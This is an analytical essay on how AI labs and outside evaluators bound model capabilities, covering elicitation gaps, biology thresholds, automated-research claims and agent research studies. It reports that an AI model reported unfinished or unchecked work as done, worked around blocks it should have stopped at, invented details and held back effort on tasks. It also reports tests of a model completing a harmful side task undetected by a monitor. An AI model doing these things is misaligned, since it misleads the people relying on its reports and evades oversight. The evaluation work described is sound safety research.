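For the expert probing and the harmful-scenario trial, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Participants generally had web search, research tools and a version that could reason at length. For the beneficial exercise and the two automated tests, Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 because it didn't expect refusals. Anthropic describes no training on task demonstrations in its account of the biological tests, and it is unclear who could have provided good enough ones.

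Anthropic did try fine-tuning for another ability, carrying out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. At first, Mythos 5 almost never managed this when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic then trained the model on successful runs from one set of tests and measured it on another. Separately, Anthropic used an automated search to find a better prompt, which raised the success rate to 9.2%. Fine-tuning helped less and made the model decline the side task more often. An evaluator who had tried only supervised fine-tuning would have underestimated the model, even with examples known to have succeeded.

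The version without refusal training also showed some signs of holding back. On a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, it considered refusing or not trying very hard. Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking that this had little effect on its conclusions:

- In the cases it saw, these thoughts did not lead to refusals or materially worse work.
- The model usually pointed out the limitations of its own work, and Anthropic expects that experts would easily have noticed and overcome any reluctance.
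- Several of the most important tests were on harmless tasks, which gave the model no such reason to hold back.

The third reason is the most convincing, because reviewers found the lack of original ideas in the beneficial exercise too. The second is weaker, because an expert who can spot an unfinished answer may still miss a good idea that the model left out. None of the three rules out the possibility that the model held back for a different reason, although Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal use found no instance of sandbagging.

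### Bounds inherited from a stronger model

Anthropic can reuse an earlier conclusion when a new model is weaker than one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 did this in May, saying that the model did not advance the capability frontier. Anthropic also concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the company's threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test.

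This is a comparison of measured scores, and an upper bound requires a comparison of ceilings. Let the stronger model have score $s_A$ and elicitation gap $g_A$, and let the new one have score $s_B$ and gap $g_B$. The new model has the lower ceiling only if

$$g_B - g_A < s_A - s_B.$$

In other words, evaluators must not have missed so much more of the new model's ability that it cancels out the difference in scores.

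A test in the June card shows how this can go wrong. Models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.7 made it about 51 times faster on average, and the newer Opus 4.8 only 33 times. But Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so the averages differed mostly because Opus 4.8 was less persistent.

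Anthropic again found that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities, meaning it could help with known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities. It described the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

Outside organisations have checked parts of this evidence. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte tested Mythos 5, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the automated tests, but Anthropic decided what the results meant. MCNAIR published an independent review of the Mythos 5.1 finding on LessWrong, based only on the public evidence. The reviewers pointed out that the finding depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May.

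The threshold's definition has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents, notes that an earlier version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current version requires the model to substitute for world-leading expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but evidence that a model substantially helps an expert team seems to count more directly under the old wording.

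Earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but argued that the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

### The claim about automated AI research

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automating research. To test the second, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

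In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 met neither condition. Anthropic used to support such claims with a set of research tasks that any model capable of speeding up research should be able to do. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one of these tasks, so they no longer support an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Anthropic now bases the claim on what employees see when they use the model and on how fast the company is progressing.

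Employees had used Mythos 5 extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic checked a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make.

| Mistake | Cases out of 886 |
|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
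| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented important details | 3 |

In one case, the model told a user it had verified a piece of software end to end, but it had never run the software. The software failed as soon as the user tried it, and the model then acknowledged that running it would have caught the error.

Such mistakes are good evidence of how the model behaves, but weaker evidence of the best it could do. The model could have run the software but didn't, and a harness that required a test run might have prevented the error. However, Anthropic's staff know a lot about getting good work out of the model and have strong reason to do so. If they still can't hand their jobs over to it, that is better evidence of the model's limits than a short test by outsiders.

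Anthropic tracks the pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's previous best model. Both scores are above the earlier trend by a similar amount. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and argues that a compounding acceleration would have put Mythos 5 further above the trend.

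Two models about two months apart may not be enough to tell whether the pace of progress has doubled. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year, or 2.5 points in two months. Doubling the pace would add another 2.5 points, while the 95% interval for Mythos 5 extends about 4 points in each direction. The two models' errors may partly cancel, since the index relies on many of the same benchmarks for both, but a doubling could still be hard to detect. Anthropic also cites internal measures of acceleration, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons.

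### Measuring outcomes instead of eliciting ability

A measure of progress avoids the main problem of fine-tuning on uncheckable tasks. Nobody has to demonstrate good research or score each idea as the model produces it. The evaluator compares the company's actual pace with the pace it would have had without AI:

$$a = \frac{\text{pace with AI}}{\text{pace without AI}}.$$

The claim is that $a$ has not stayed at 2 or more. The company can observe the numerator if it can agree on a measure of progress, but it has to estimate the denominator, because nobody can watch the same company do the same research without AI.

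Even a perfect estimate of $a$ would describe only what people achieved with the model. Suppose AI makes engineering ten times faster, engineering takes up half of a research project, and the other half doesn't change. The project then takes 55% of the original time, so $a$ is about 1.8 and the company would not report a doubling. Anthropic says that its acceleration is concentrated in engineering and not in research judgement. If staff later found a way to use the same model for the other half, $a$ could rise without any new ability in the model.

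Outcome measures also come late. A developer can see that a model has doubled progress only after it has happened, which makes these measures hard to use when deciding whether to release that model.

Anthropic's June finding may already be out of date. Taken literally, METR's October estimates for the company imply that AI alone had sped up progress on well-defined tasks by a factor of about 1.8. But METR's range for that factor runs from about 1.2 to 2.6, so it's unclear whether Anthropic had passed its twofold mark.

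### METR's judgements

METR also tested Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. In the passage that Anthropic published, METR said that these tasks could not provide an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", but said that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic. Anthropic considered this consistent with its own finding, and it is, though METR's statement is more cautious and is specific to projects of that length.

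In June, METR made a similar claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that the model would not enable fully automated AI research or reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, so it inferred this from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Neither shows how well Sol would choose a research question or recognise a dead end.

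METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition of this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

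This is a claim of success, so it sets a lower bound on what the system can do. It also implies that the system is not yet a full researcher, which is the company's goal for 2028, but it doesn't show how far the system is from that goal.

OpenAI says it published because the public needs to know how AI is speeding up research inside leading companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, at the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers of that acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

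Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. It adds that most of the evidence concerns spending. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that one of OpenAI's figures, 3.1 workdays of agent labour, shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduces a chart in which every category of research activity has grown since the start of the year. Activity is easier to count than progress, but it also rises when an agent repeats a failed experiment.

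### Asking the original authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a more independent test of research ability. They took the central questions from two AI papers that were not yet public and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference. This is similar to a withheld-answer test, but with months of unpublished work in place of an answer key.

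The authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and needed only occasional help with the setup. Their judgement was much worse. They started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its budget for using the model.

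This is direct evidence about open-ended research, but it doesn't establish the limit of what the agents could do. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to find the best the agents could do and gave them an extra day when their first drafts fell short, but didn't train the models. An agent that stops early with money left may be capable of more. Telling the agents to explore for longer and use their remaining budget didn't fix this. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

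Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were so poor that these biases are unlikely to explain the rejections. They released the reviews and much of the other material so that others could check.

The study is also evidence that experts can underestimate AI agents. Before the results were known, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy to predict them. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors that they couldn't resolve, which did not happen.

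The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, evaluators could eventually use their scores as a reward for reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish this, because both of the agents' papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. An evaluator could start by testing whether the same AI reviewers score the original authors' papers higher.
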